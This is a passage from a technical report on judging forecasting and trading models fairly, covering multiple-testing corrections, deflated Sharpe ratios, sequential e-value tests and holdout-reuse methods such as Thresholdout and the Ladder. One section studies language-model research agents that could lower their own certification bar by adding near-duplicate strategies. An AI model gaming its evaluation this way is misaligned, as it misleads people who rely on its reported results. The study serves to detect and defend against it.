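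Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, works out when a random-feature regression can beat a forecast of zero. If the penalty is below a certain level, it can't, however strong the signal is. With a large enough penalty it usually can, but a weaker signal needs a larger penalty, and the signal must be stronger if the relationship changes after training. Portfolios that Laguerre built using an estimate of the minimum penalty did better than a strategy that bets on short-term reversals. This supports heavily penalised complex models, but not the unpenalised version that Nagel examined.

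### When a poor score hides a signal

Evaluators can make the opposite mistake of treating a poor score as proof that there is nothing to predict. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, propose a way to calculate how much predictability could exist despite a poor score.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise in each outcome. As in Nagel's formula, the forecast for each test month is a weighted sum of training outcomes. Those outcomes contain noise, so the forecast does too. If $w_{ts}$ is the weight on training outcome $s$ in the forecast for test month $t$, the noise adds $\sigma^2\sum_s w_{ts}^2$ to the expected squared error. Let $L$ be the average of $\sum_s w_{ts}^2$ over the test months. Then, apart from sampling error,

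$$\text{squared error} = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 L + \text{error in estimating the signal} \;\ge\; \sigma^2(1+L)$$

The evaluator knows the squared error and can calculate $L$ from the weights, which gives an upper limit for $\sigma^2$. Dividing by the average squared outcome turns this into a lower limit for the true R²:

$$R^2_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{R^2_{OS} + L}{1+L}$$

Both R² figures use a baseline of zero. Chen, Kelly and Malamud call $L$ the *limits-to-learning gap*.

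For example, suppose the forecast is the average of the past 12 returns. Each weight is 1/12, so $L = 12 \times (1/12)^2 = 0.083$. If returns are pure noise with an average of zero, the expected out-of-sample R² is −8.3% and the bound is zero. Now suppose the measured R² is −7%. The bound becomes

$$\frac{-0.07+0.083}{1.083} \approx 1.2\%$$

The forecast was bad, but less bad than pure noise would have made it, and the difference counts as signal in the formula. Over 420 test months, chance alone shifts this R² by about 2 percentage points in either direction, so a value of 1.2% is not evidence of a signal. The published method therefore subtracts a margin for sampling error.

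Flexible models can have a much larger $L$. With an $L$ of 0.5 and a measured R² of −20%, the bound is 20%.

Chen, Kelly and Malamud applied the method to US market returns and 13 other financial series, using up to 20,000 random features. They trained the models on data from 1933–1989 and tested them on data from 1990–2024. The R² for market returns was negative, but they conclude that the true R² is at least 20%. At 95% confidence, the lower limit was 19% with one type of random feature and 9% with another. The best forecasting models they tried had an R² of 1–2%.

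Campbell and Thompson's formula implies that an investor who knew a signal with an R² of 20% could multiply the average excess return more than twentyfold. Chen, Kelly and Malamud would answer that the relationship is too complicated to learn from the available data, so nobody can exploit the signal. This answer is consistent, but it makes the estimate hard to check, so its credibility depends heavily on the assumptions.

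The most important assumption is that the noise has the same variance throughout. Suppose there is no signal, $L$ is 1, and the noise variance is 40% lower in the training period than in the test period. The measured R² would be −60%, and the formula would imply a true R² of at least 20%. Chen, Kelly and Malamud try to prevent this by subtracting each series' average over the previous 36 months, dividing by its standard deviation over the same months, and limiting extreme values. They also simulated noise with changing volatility and report that the method still worked.

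Preparing the data this way creates some predictability. The 36-month average is known in advance, so subtracting it from an unpredictable return leaves a series with a true R² of about 2.7%. That is far below 20%, but more than five times the weak signal in this report's examples.

The confidence level is also doubtful, because the 9% and 19% are the highest lower limits across models with different numbers of features. Choosing the highest introduces selection bias.

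The other series give the method some support. The best forecasting models tended to do better on series with higher bounds, and one version of the bound had a correlation of 0.80 with the best R² found. For the Treasury bill rate, the bound and the best R² were both 10%. But for the dividend-price ratio, the lower bounds were 24% and 33%, and no model achieved an R² above 2%.

The bound is most convincing as a reason not to read too much into a negative R². Using it to estimate how predictable the stock market is would require stronger evidence that the noise assumptions hold. The bound is also in tension with the original claim about complexity. If 57 years of training data are too few to learn the relationship, it is hard to see how a model could have learned it from 12 months.

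### Checks to run on a flexible model

1. Write the forecast as weights on past outcomes and plot them. If the method is not linear, change one training outcome at a time, refit the model and record how the forecast moves.
2. Turn the pattern of weights into the simplest rule that reproduces it, and test whether the model adds anything to that rule.
3. Alter the outcomes so that the claimed signal disappears or reverses, and rerun the whole procedure many times, including any tuning.
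4. Scramble the information in the predictors but keep their persistence and changes in volatility. Before running the test, write down what each explanation predicts.
5. Add an artificial signal of known size to the outcomes. If the procedure can't find it, a poor score on the real data says little about whether a signal exists.
6. Decide whether users will run one random draw or average several, and score the forecast they would actually use. Treat large and small models the same way.
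7. Compare the model with a forecast of zero or no change as well as with other fitted models, and give every model the same choice about a constant term.
8. Report results by sub-period.
9. If the score is poor, compare it with the score that the same model gets on pure noise. Before attributing a better result to a signal, check whether the noise was equally large in the training and test periods.

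## Correcting a result for the number of models tried

If an evaluator has scored many models on the same data, the best score needs a correction for luck. The standard corrections compare it with the best score that a search of the same size would produce if every model were useless. They differ in what they guarantee and in how much the evaluator must know about the search.

### Bonferroni and the false discovery rate

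The *p-value* of a result is the probability that a useless model would do at least as well by luck. The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. If the evaluator accepts only results with corrected p-values below 5%, the chance of at least one false discovery is at most 5%, however closely related the models are.

This protection makes real signals much harder to detect when they are weak. In the earlier example of one real predictor among 20 useless ones, Bonferroni raises the required t-statistic from 1.96 to 3.04, which the real predictor would reach only about 10% of the time.

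Controlling the *false discovery rate* promises less. On average, at most 5% of the accepted models will be useless. One version, which works however the tests are related, sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\cdot\frac{0.05}{1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1M}$$

It accepts that model and all those with smaller p-values.

*Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) compares the methods on six trading strategies with p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five and so on, and stops at the first result that is not significant after this adjustment.

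| Method | Promise | Strategies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Each useless strategy has a 5% chance of passing | 5 |
| Bonferroni | At most a 5% chance of any false discovery | 1 |
| Holm | The same as Bonferroni | 2 |
| False discovery rate | At most 5% of discoveries are false, on average | 4 |

Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. Controlling the false discovery rate suits someone who will use many of the accepted models and can tolerate a few bad ones. It is less suitable for someone who will use only one, because the 5% is an average over all the accepted models and the chosen one may be doubtful.

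Harvey and Liu also translate the corrections into Sharpe ratios. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a p-value of 0.0008. If it was the best of 200 independent tries, the corrected p-value is $1-(1-0.0008)^{200}$, or about 0.15. In a single test, that p-value corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. By the same calculation, a ratio of 0.5 would fall almost to zero, while 1.25 would fall by about a fifth. Harvey and Liu reject the common practice of halving every reported Sharpe ratio because it cuts low ratios too little and high ratios too much.

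### White's reality check

The Bonferroni correction is as strict for 1,000 variants of one idea as for 1,000 unrelated ideas. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) avoids this by estimating from the data how the models' results are correlated.

1. For every model $k$ and each of the $n$ test periods, calculate the loss differential against the baseline. Let $\bar d_k$ be the model's average.
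2. Record the best result, $V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k$.
3. Draw $n$ test dates at random with replacement. Draw them in short runs of consecutive dates if neighbouring results are related, and use the same dates for every model.
4. Calculate each model's average on these dates, $\bar d_k^*$, and subtract its original average. The differences vary around zero, as the averages would if no model had any advantage over the baseline.
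5. Record the largest difference, $V^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar d_k^*-\bar d_k)$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of the $V^*$ values that are at least as large as $V$.

Using the same dates for every model preserves the correlations between them. If two models are nearly identical, their differences rise and fall together, so the second adds almost nothing to the maximum. The evaluator doesn't need to refit any model, but must include every model tried, even those abandoned early.

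White tested 3,654 regressions that forecast the daily return of the S&P 500. Each used three of 29 indicators, such as recent price trends, and the baseline used only the average past return. The test covered 758 days from 1991 to 1994.

| Measure | Baseline | Best model | p-value, ignoring the search | Reality check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.641% | 0.637% | 0.107 | 0.367 |
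| Days with the correct direction | 50.8% | 54.7% | 0.0036 | 0.204 |

The best model had an out-of-sample R² of about 1.2%, more than twice that of the real weak signal in earlier examples, but luck could easily explain it. If White had reported only that model, its result for predicting direction would have looked very convincing. A Bonferroni correction would have raised that result's p-value to 1, because the correction ignores how similar the regressions are.

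White's test can miss a good model when the comparison also includes many poor ones. Step 4 treats every model as if it were exactly as good as the baseline, even those that are clearly much worse, so adding a thousand erratic, poor models raises the typical $V^*$.

Peter Hansen's *superior predictive ability* test, published in 2005, makes two changes. It divides each model's average by its standard error, so erratic models no longer dominate the maximum. It also stops treating clearly inferior models as equal to the baseline. With 758 test days, the usual cutoff is about 1.9 standard errors below the baseline. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) note in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* that the second change, called re-centring, gives the test more power. They also describe Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's stepwise extension, which identifies all the models that beat the baseline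 instead of testing only the best.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The reality check needs the full record of every model's results. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a correction that needs much less. It starts by estimating the highest Sharpe ratio that luck alone would produce:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[0.423\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+0.577\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{eN}\right)\right]$$

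Here $N$ is the number of independent trials, $V$ is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The second step compares the winner's Sharpe ratio, $SR$, with this bar:

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\,SR+\frac{g_4-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of returns in the track record, and all the Sharpe ratios are per period, not annual. The denominator adjusts for the skewness $g_3$ and kurtosis $g_4$ of the returns, because occasional crashes make the estimated Sharpe ratio less reliable.

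Suppose a researcher tries 100 strategies on ten years of monthly returns, so $T = 120$. The best has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.25, or 0.87 a year, with a skewness of −0.5 and a kurtosis of 5. The 100 Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.09. The term in square brackets is 2.53, so the bar is $0.09 \times 2.53 = 0.228$, and

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(0.25-0.228)\times 10.9}{1.09}\right) \approx 0.59$$

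The next table changes only the number of trials.

| Independent trials | Monthly Sharpe ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.142 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.228 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.293 | 33% |

The 59% is not the probability that the strategy works. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing these two probabilities among the common errors in using Sharpe ratios.

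Requiring a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 95%, a common cutoff, does not give a 5% rate of false discoveries. With 100 independent, useless strategies and normally distributed returns, the best would need a t-statistic of about 4.2 to pass, and would reach it in roughly 0.15% of searches. A one-sided Bonferroni test at the 5% level would require only 3.3. The deflated Sharpe ratio is stricter because it first subtracts the expected effect of luck and then requires what remains to be significant.

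Published results often fail this correction by a wide margin. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) reports a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.42 for the best of 901 versions of a strategy that trades Coca-Cola shares against PepsiCo's. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 545 recorded trials and only 139 test days, which set the threshold at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized. None of the paper's strategies came close. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues advise trying no more than 45 variations of a strategy on five years of daily data. By the formula above, the best of 45 useless variations has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of 1.

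### The probability of backtest overfitting

A *backtest* is a simulation of a trading strategy on past data. Bailey, Borwein and co-authors also proposed the *probability of backtest overfitting*, which measures whether choosing the strategy with the best backtest helps to find one that does well on other data.

1. Divide the history into an even number of equal blocks, for example 16.
2. Choose eight of the blocks and find the strategy that did best on them.
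3. Rank that strategy against all the others on the remaining eight blocks.
4. Repeat for every possible choice of eight blocks, of which there are 12,870.
5. Calculate the share of cases in which the chosen strategy ranked below the median.

If all the strategies are useless, this share averages about 50%, because performance on one half doesn't predict performance on the other. The course text *Backtesting and Validation* recommends rejecting the backtest if the share is above 5%.

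A weak signal is unlikely to meet that limit. In the example with 600 months of data and one real predictor among 20 useless ones, the real predictor would rank first in a 300-month sample only about 29% of the time. The probability of overfitting would be about 40%, close to its value for pure noise.

The measure also depends on how the strategies compare with each other, not on whether they work. If 20 variants of a real signal are equally good, the choice between them is luck and the result is again about 50%. If all the strategies lose money but one reliably loses the least, the result is close to zero. Harvey and Liu make the related point that their own method can accept every strategy in a group if all of them are real. The probability of backtest overfitting is therefore a better test of a selection procedure than of the strategy it selects.

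*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) combines the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of overfitting, Hansen's test and two other checks into a single score. In simulated markets, the score ranked a strategy with a real advantage above one without it 98.9% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the deflated Sharpe ratio alone. In a preplanned test on new market data, the score was not significantly related to later performance. Santoni and colleagues think few of the strategies in that test had any real advantage, in which case no score could have ranked them well.

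### How many trials were there?

Most of these corrections require the number of trials, which researchers rarely record. Harvey and Liu point to more than 300 published factors for explaining stock returns, but suspect that researchers tried thousands more without publishing them.

A team that controls its own software can record every model it tries. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) requires every strategy proposed by a language model to go through the same evaluation program, which records it automatically. The log is complete for that search, but it can't include what other people tried on the same data or what the model learned from their results.

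If no log of the models tried exists, a reader can estimate how many tries would be expected to produce the winner's Sharpe ratio by luck. In the worked example, that number is about 200 independent tries. A reader who thinks the researcher could easily have tried that many should not treat the ratio as strong evidence of a real signal.

Even a complete log doesn't settle the number, because similar strategies succeed and fail together. There are several ways to estimate an *effective number of trials*:

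- **Average correlation.** If the returns of $N$ strategies have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the effective number is $N/(1+(N-1)\bar\rho)$. With 100 strategies and an average correlation of 0.05, it is about 17.
- **Eigenvalues.** The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix show how many independent patterns account for most of the variation. Santoni and colleagues use a related method on the strategies' settings instead of their returns.
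- **Clustering.** An algorithm sorts strategies into groups with similar returns and counts the groups. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) describes a version that also supplies the variance needed for the deflated Sharpe ratio.

*Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) used clustering to reduce 2,304 trials to nine. Even with nine trials, the strategy's Sharpe ratio of 0.09 was below the bar of 0.11, and the deflated ratio was 0.40. A result that fails with the lowest plausible count can be rejected without settling the exact count, but one that passes only after such a large reduction depends heavily on the clustering.

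By a rough estimate, White's 3,654 regressions raised the p-value for direction about as much as 63 independent tries would have. For squared error, the equivalent number was only about four. The effective number of tries therefore depends on the measure and on how extreme the result is, even for the same set of models. This is a good reason to use the reality check or Hansen's test when the full results are available.

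With adaptive reuse, even a complete log of the models tried understates the extent of the search, because it leaves out the models that the researcher would have tried if earlier results had been different.

### When the search can lower its own bar

Automated research agents make long adaptive searches cheap. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) studied a system in which a language model proposes a trading strategy, a program tests it on past data, and a critic uses the result to guide the next proposal. Searching through 100 strategies cost $2 to $7.

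Researchers usually apply the deflated Sharpe ratio after a search ends. Gençay instead recalculated the threshold $SR_0$ after every trial and let the system certify a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio exceeded the threshold both at the time of its trial and at the end of the search. Under this procedure, the search's own trials can lower the threshold.

Suppose the search adds a strategy whose Sharpe ratio equals the average of the previous $N$. The standard deviation of the ratios falls by a fraction of about $1/(2N)$. The term in square brackets rises because there is one more trial, but only by about $1/(2N\ln N)$. The net change in the bar is approximately

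$$-\frac{1}{2N}\left(1-\frac{1}{\ln N}\right)$$

which is negative once there are more than two trials. In the worked example, adding 30 strategies of average quality would raise the winner's deflated Sharpe ratio from 59% to 67%. Adding 400 would raise it to 90%, although the winner's own record hasn't changed.

Gençay calls this *variance dilution* and tests two defences. The first sets a minimum for the variance, based on earlier searches. The second never lets the bar fall below its previous maximum. He replayed 12 recorded searches and inserted 30 near-copies of average strategies into each. The bar fell by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio with no defence and 0.05 with the minimum variance. The second defence kept the bar in place, as intended.

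A script inserted those copies, so the experiment shows that the loophole exists but not that agents will use it. The evidence that they will is weaker. A median of 69% of the strategies were near-duplicates of earlier ones when the critic could see an unprotected bar, compared with 65% when it saw only the ordinary results and 64% with a bar that could not fall. These differences are in the predicted direction, but each figure comes from only three searches.

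Using an effective number of trials during the search would make the loophole worse, because near-copies would then lower both parts of the formula. Gençay therefore used the full count in the bar and calculated the effective number afterwards. About 100 trials were equivalent to 6 to 8 independent trials by the eigenvalue method and 10 to 32 by the average-correlation method.

The searches used 2017–2021 data for most US stock strategies and tested the selected strategies on 2022–2025 data. All 16 searches without the bar reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 searches with it certified none. No selected strategy, with or without the bar, had a Sharpe ratio significantly different from zero on the later data.

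Rejecting most of these strategies was correct if they were useless, but the experiment doesn't measure how often the bar would reject a good one. Gençay did not include any strategy with a known advantage, and the later data were sufficient to detect only annual Sharpe ratios of about 0.9 or more.

The bar also has no guaranteed error rate. It equals the expected best result from luck alone, and the best of 100 independent, useless strategies would exceed it about 44% of the time. The agents' strategies passed much less often, probably because they were so similar that they amounted to fewer independent tries.

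Stopping a search once the bar had been at or above the best result for three trials in a row avoided most of the trials. Searches stopped this way ended after eight or nine trials and also certified nothing.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

An ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher fixed the amount of data in advance. Someone who checks a strategy every day and stops at the first p-value below 5% gives the strategy another chance each day to pass by luck. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that allows daily checks and also limits the effect of trying many strategies.

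The method works like a series of bets against the claim that a strategy is useless. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money. If the strategy's next return, after costs and scaled to lie between −1 and 1, is $Y_t$, and the evaluator bets a fraction $\lambda_t$ of the money, the total after $t$ days is

$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1+\lambda_s Y_s)$$

The evaluator must choose each bet before seeing the return. If the strategy's expected scaled return is never positive, the money is never expected to grow, and by *Ville's inequality* the probability of it ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can look every day and stop at any time, because this limit applies at all times. Statisticians call the total at any stopping time an *e-value*.

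When testing many strategies, the evaluator divides a 5% error allowance among them, as in a Bonferroni correction. A strategy that receives a share $\pi$ of the allowance must reach $1/(0.05\,\pi)$ units, so with 24 equal shares the threshold is 480 units. Strategies can be added during the research, provided the shares of all strategies ever tested add up to no more than one. The chance of ever accepting a useless strategy is then at most 5%.

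The guarantee holds only if the evaluator records the exact strategy and its share before the test begins, and tests it only on later returns. Changing a setting creates a new strategy, which needs its own share. Abandoning a strategy does not free its share for reuse, because the strategy has already had a chance to succeed by luck.

Benhamou and colleagues ran two simulations with 3,000 repetitions each. The first used 24 calendar-based trading rules, such as holding shares around the end of each month, and randomly reversed the sign of each day's returns so that no rule had a real advantage. In the second, a program repeatedly picked whichever of 32 random series had recently done best and began testing it. The table shows how often each method accepted at least one useless strategy.

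| Method | 24 fixed rules | Strategies picked for recent success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, repeated | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| Threshold of 20 for every strategy | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| Shared error allowance | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Trading costs made the fixed rules lose money on average, so they rarely passed even the threshold of 20. The random series were a harder test because their expected return was exactly zero. They show that the shared allowance works even when past results determine which strategy comes next.

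The protection makes real advantages slow to detect. In tests with an artificial advantage over 2,868 trading days, the method never detected one worth 4.8% a year before costs. It detected an advantage of 14.4% in 70% of cases, typically after about nine years, and one of 19.2% in 99%. Applying the same threshold only on the last day detected the 14.4% advantage in 67% of cases. That comparison understates how much harder detection becomes when the test allows looking at any time, because reaching 480 units requires a t-statistic of about 3.5 even with the best-sized bets, while an ordinary Bonferroni test at a fixed end date would need about 2.9.

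On the actual returns from 2015 to 2026, the method accepted none of the 24 rules, and the highest total was 1.93 units. Only two rules made money on average, so there was little for it to detect. In January 2016, repeated ordinary testing accepted a rule that lost 0.9% a year over the full period.

A strategy can also pass the test correctly and later stop working. Its gains from good years stay in the total, so passing does not show that the advantage still exists. Benhamou and colleagues suggest letting each approval expire and requiring a new test on later returns, with a new share of the allowance.

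An evaluator can apply Gençay's bar to thousands of ideas using existing data, but it doesn't guarantee an error rate. The method of Benhamou and colleagues does, but the evaluator has to wait for new data to test each new idea. For a monthly signal with an R² of 0.5%, the logarithm of the total grows by about 0.0025 a month, even if the evaluator knows the signal exactly and sizes the bets optimally. At that rate, the total would take about 100 years to reach 20 units and about 206 years to reach 480.

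## Limiting what each look at the test set reveals

When earlier test results guide the choice of later models, even a complete list of the models tried understates the extent of the search. *Adaptive data analysis* is the study of how to get reliable answers from data reused in this way. Its main remedy is to reveal less about each result, which also makes small real improvements harder to detect.

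### A majority vote of random answers

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the organiser tells participants what share they got right. A participant who knows nothing about the subject can do the following.

1. Submit 100 sheets of random answers.
2. Reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below half, so that it now scores above half.
3. For each question, take the majority answer of the 100 sheets.
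4. Submit the resulting sheet.

The last sheet will score about 60%, but the same method would get 50% on new questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version that discards the low-scoring sheets and would score about 57% here. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives code that reverses the answers on those sheets instead.

The 60% follows from a short calculation. With $n$ questions, the number of right answers on a random sheet has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n/2$. On average, this number differs from $n/2$ by about 0.8 standard deviations, or $0.4\sqrt n$ answers. After step 2, each sheet is therefore right on any given question with probability $\tfrac12 + 0.4/\sqrt n$, which is 51.3% when $n$ is 1,000.

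Now count each right vote as +1 and each wrong vote as −1. The votes of $k$ sheets on one question have an expected total of $0.8k/\sqrt n$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt k$. The majority is right when the total is positive, which has probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.8\,k/\sqrt n}{\sqrt k}\right) = \Phi\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ as in the deflated Sharpe ratio. For 100 sheets and 1,000 questions, this is $\Phi(0.25)$, or about 60%.

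| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority sheet | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% | 50% |

The second column shows the selection bias from independent reuse, which grows very slowly. Someone who only picked the best of many random sheets would need several billion to reach 60%.

The majority sheet does so much better because it depends on which of the 100 sheets scored above half. There are $2^{100}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{30}$, and the participant learned from the scores which one to use. The boost that chance gives the best score among $N$ fixed models grows roughly with $\sqrt{\ln N}$, which is proportional to $\sqrt k$ when $N = 2^k$. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point out that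 the attack is barely adaptive, since only the last submission depends on earlier scores. They also note that the final vote resembles ordinary ways of combining models.

Inflating a score through repeated submissions is harder when each test item has more possible answers. Feldman and co-authors prove that the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of equally plausible answers. They also tried the attack on ImageNet, a set of photographs with 1,000 categories and 50,000 test images. Starting from a good model's predictions, their best attack gained about 3 percentage points with 5,000 submissions.

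An attacker who already knows some of the answers can concentrate on the rest. A participant who knows 800 of the 1,000 yes-or-no answers and guesses the others has a true score of 90%. If the participant varied the 200 guesses at random across 100 submissions and then took a majority vote, the reported score would rise to about 94%.

### Answering only yes or no

An evaluator can protect the test set by reducing the number of patterns that the results can form. Suppose the evaluator says only whether a model passed, and closes the test set after the third pass or the hundredth model. The modeller's choice of each model can depend only on the earlier passes and failures, so at most

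$$\binom{100}{1}+\binom{100}{2}+\binom{100}{3} = 166{,}750$$

different tests could ever take place. A Bonferroni correction for all of them limits the chance of any false pass to 5%, however the modeller reacts to the results.

| What the evaluator allows | Possible tests | t-statistic required |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models fixed in advance | 100 | 3.3 |
| 100 adaptive models, closing after three passes | 166,750 | 5.0 |
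| 100 adaptive models, any number of passes | About $10^{30}$ | 11.7 |

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this kind of counting in a procedure called SparseValidate. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same counting to AI agents that modify themselves and test each change on the same benchmark. Under its method, REUSE, the agent learns only whether each change passed, and the allowed error is divided among all possible histories of decisions.

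This protection makes real but weak signals hard to detect. The real predictor from the earlier examples, with an expected t-statistic of 1.7, would pass a threshold of 5.0 about once in 2,000 attempts.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and co-authors also propose a method that gives numerical answers. The analyst can use the training set freely but can access the test set (the *holdout*) only through a program named Thresholdout. The evaluator gives the program a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget. For each model the analyst submits, the program works as follows.

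1. Calculate the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold plus some noise, return the training score.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout score plus some noise, and reduce the budget by one.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

While the two sets agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. The noise provides *differential privacy*, meaning that changing any one holdout case would hardly change the probability of any answer. Models based on such answers can't depend much on the chance features of a particular holdout, so their scores on that holdout stay close to their true quality.

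Questions on which the training and holdout scores agree don't use up the budget, so the total number of questions can be enormous. The budget limits only how often the training score can be wrong, and Hardt describes this limit as growing roughly with the square of the number of holdout cases. Because of the constants in the proof, however, the theorem requires about 14 million holdout cases to keep 100 answers within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and co-authors used much less conservative settings in their experiments and do not intend the theoretical values for direct use.

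Their main simulation imitates an analyst who seems careful. It used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 variables, and a coin toss decided every label. The analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in both. The analyst then predicted each label by a vote among the 500 of these variables with the largest training correlations.

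With an ordinary holdout, the resulting classifier had a reported accuracy of over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. Checking each variable on the holdout had turned the holdout into a second training set. The arithmetic is the same as for the random answer sheets. The selected variables had holdout correlations averaging about 1.5 standard errors instead of 0.8, and $\Phi(1.5\sqrt{500/10{,}000})$ is about 63%.

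With a threshold of 4 percentage points, Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, though the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 points. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables were truly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

Each of those 20 variables had an R² of about 0.4%, so the signals were weak in this report's sense. But with 10,000 cases, each real correlation was about six standard errors from zero. With 600 months of returns, it would be about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the simulation doesn't show that the method can find weak signals in small samples.

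In small samples, Thresholdout may not check a weak signal. Suppose the analyst has 600 training months and 600 holdout months, and measures how often a forecast gets the direction right. For a useless forecast fixed in advance, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A real signal with an R² of 0.5% raises the score only from 50% to about 52%. If a useless model scored 53% in training and 50% on the holdout, Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points would usually return the training score of 53%. With a lower threshold, chance differences would soon use up the budget.

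### The Ladder

A competition organiser needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt use this to design a simpler method, called the Ladder. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$, such as 1 percentage point, and does the following for each submission.

1. Calculate its error on the test set.
2. If the error is lower than the published best by more than $\eta$, publish the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
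3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

The second rule keeps most of the random sheets' scores hidden. Even without a minimum step, 100 random sheets would set only about five records on average, so an attacker would have few scores to use in the majority vote. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 yes-or-no labels. An ordinary leaderboard showed a steadily improving score, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance for the best of the same number of random sheets.

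Let $R(f_i)$ be the true error of submission $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $R_t$ the published best after $t$ submissions. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, Blum and Hardt prove that

$$\Pr\left(\left|\min_{i\le t}R(f_i)-R_t\right|>\varepsilon+\eta\right)\le \exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2n+\left(\frac1\eta+2\right)\ln\frac{4t}{\eta}+1\right)$$

The term with $1/\eta$ comes from counting histories again. The published error can fall by at least $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times before it reaches zero, which limits what participants can learn. A smaller step gives more precise scores but allows more updates. With the best choice of step, the error bound is proportional to

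$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

for $k$ submissions. The number of submissions therefore matters little, but the bound shrinks slowly as the test set grows. For 100 submissions and 95% confidence, it is about 33 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 3 points with a million. The Ladder does much better than this against the simple majority attack, but the theorem alone can't justify trusting a one-point lead.

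Blum and Hardt therefore give a version of the Ladder that sets the step size from the data. It publishes a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best on the same questions. They call the rule a heuristic because it does not correct for repeated or adaptive testing. When they replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality competition, the rule changed the order of only two of the final top ten and three of the public top ten. After a Bonferroni correction, only two of the other nine leading submissions differed significantly from the first, so most of the small gaps that a Ladder would ignore were indistinguishable from noise.

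Participants who know some answers can get around the Ladder. They deliberately answer some easy questions wrong at first, then correct a few with each submission, so that every submission beats the last by enough to earn a published score. By subtracting the contribution of the answers they know, they can work out how well their random guesses on the other questions did. Hardt's *Shaky Ladder* counters this by adding noise to both the comparison and the published score. Its error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/5}$, where $n$ is the size of the test set, compared with $n^{-1/3}$ for the Ladder.

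In Hardt's simulations, adding noise three times as large as the chance variation in a random sheet's score mostly neutralised the majority attack. With 1,000 questions, that noise is 4.7 percentage points. By the formula above, it would cut the attack's score after 100 random sheets from 60% to about 53%. But it would also make a score from 1,000 questions only as precise as an exact score from 100.

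Even without added noise, the Ladder can hide real progress. If a developer makes successive improvements of 0.3 points each and the step is 1 point, the published score won't change until the fourth, and the developer won't know which changes helped.

The automatic step doesn't solve this for forecasts of stock returns. Suppose the first published score is the baseline's, and a forecaster knows exactly how a signal with an R² of 0.5% predicts returns. Over 600 months, the expected improvement in squared error is 0.5% of the variance of returns, with a standard error of about 0.58%. The Ladder would publish this real improvement about 45% of the time. If the forecaster instead submitted 20 useless forecasts that were unrelated to one another and varied as much as the real one, the Ladder would publish at least one of them as an improvement about 47% of the time.

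### Leaderboards with several criteria

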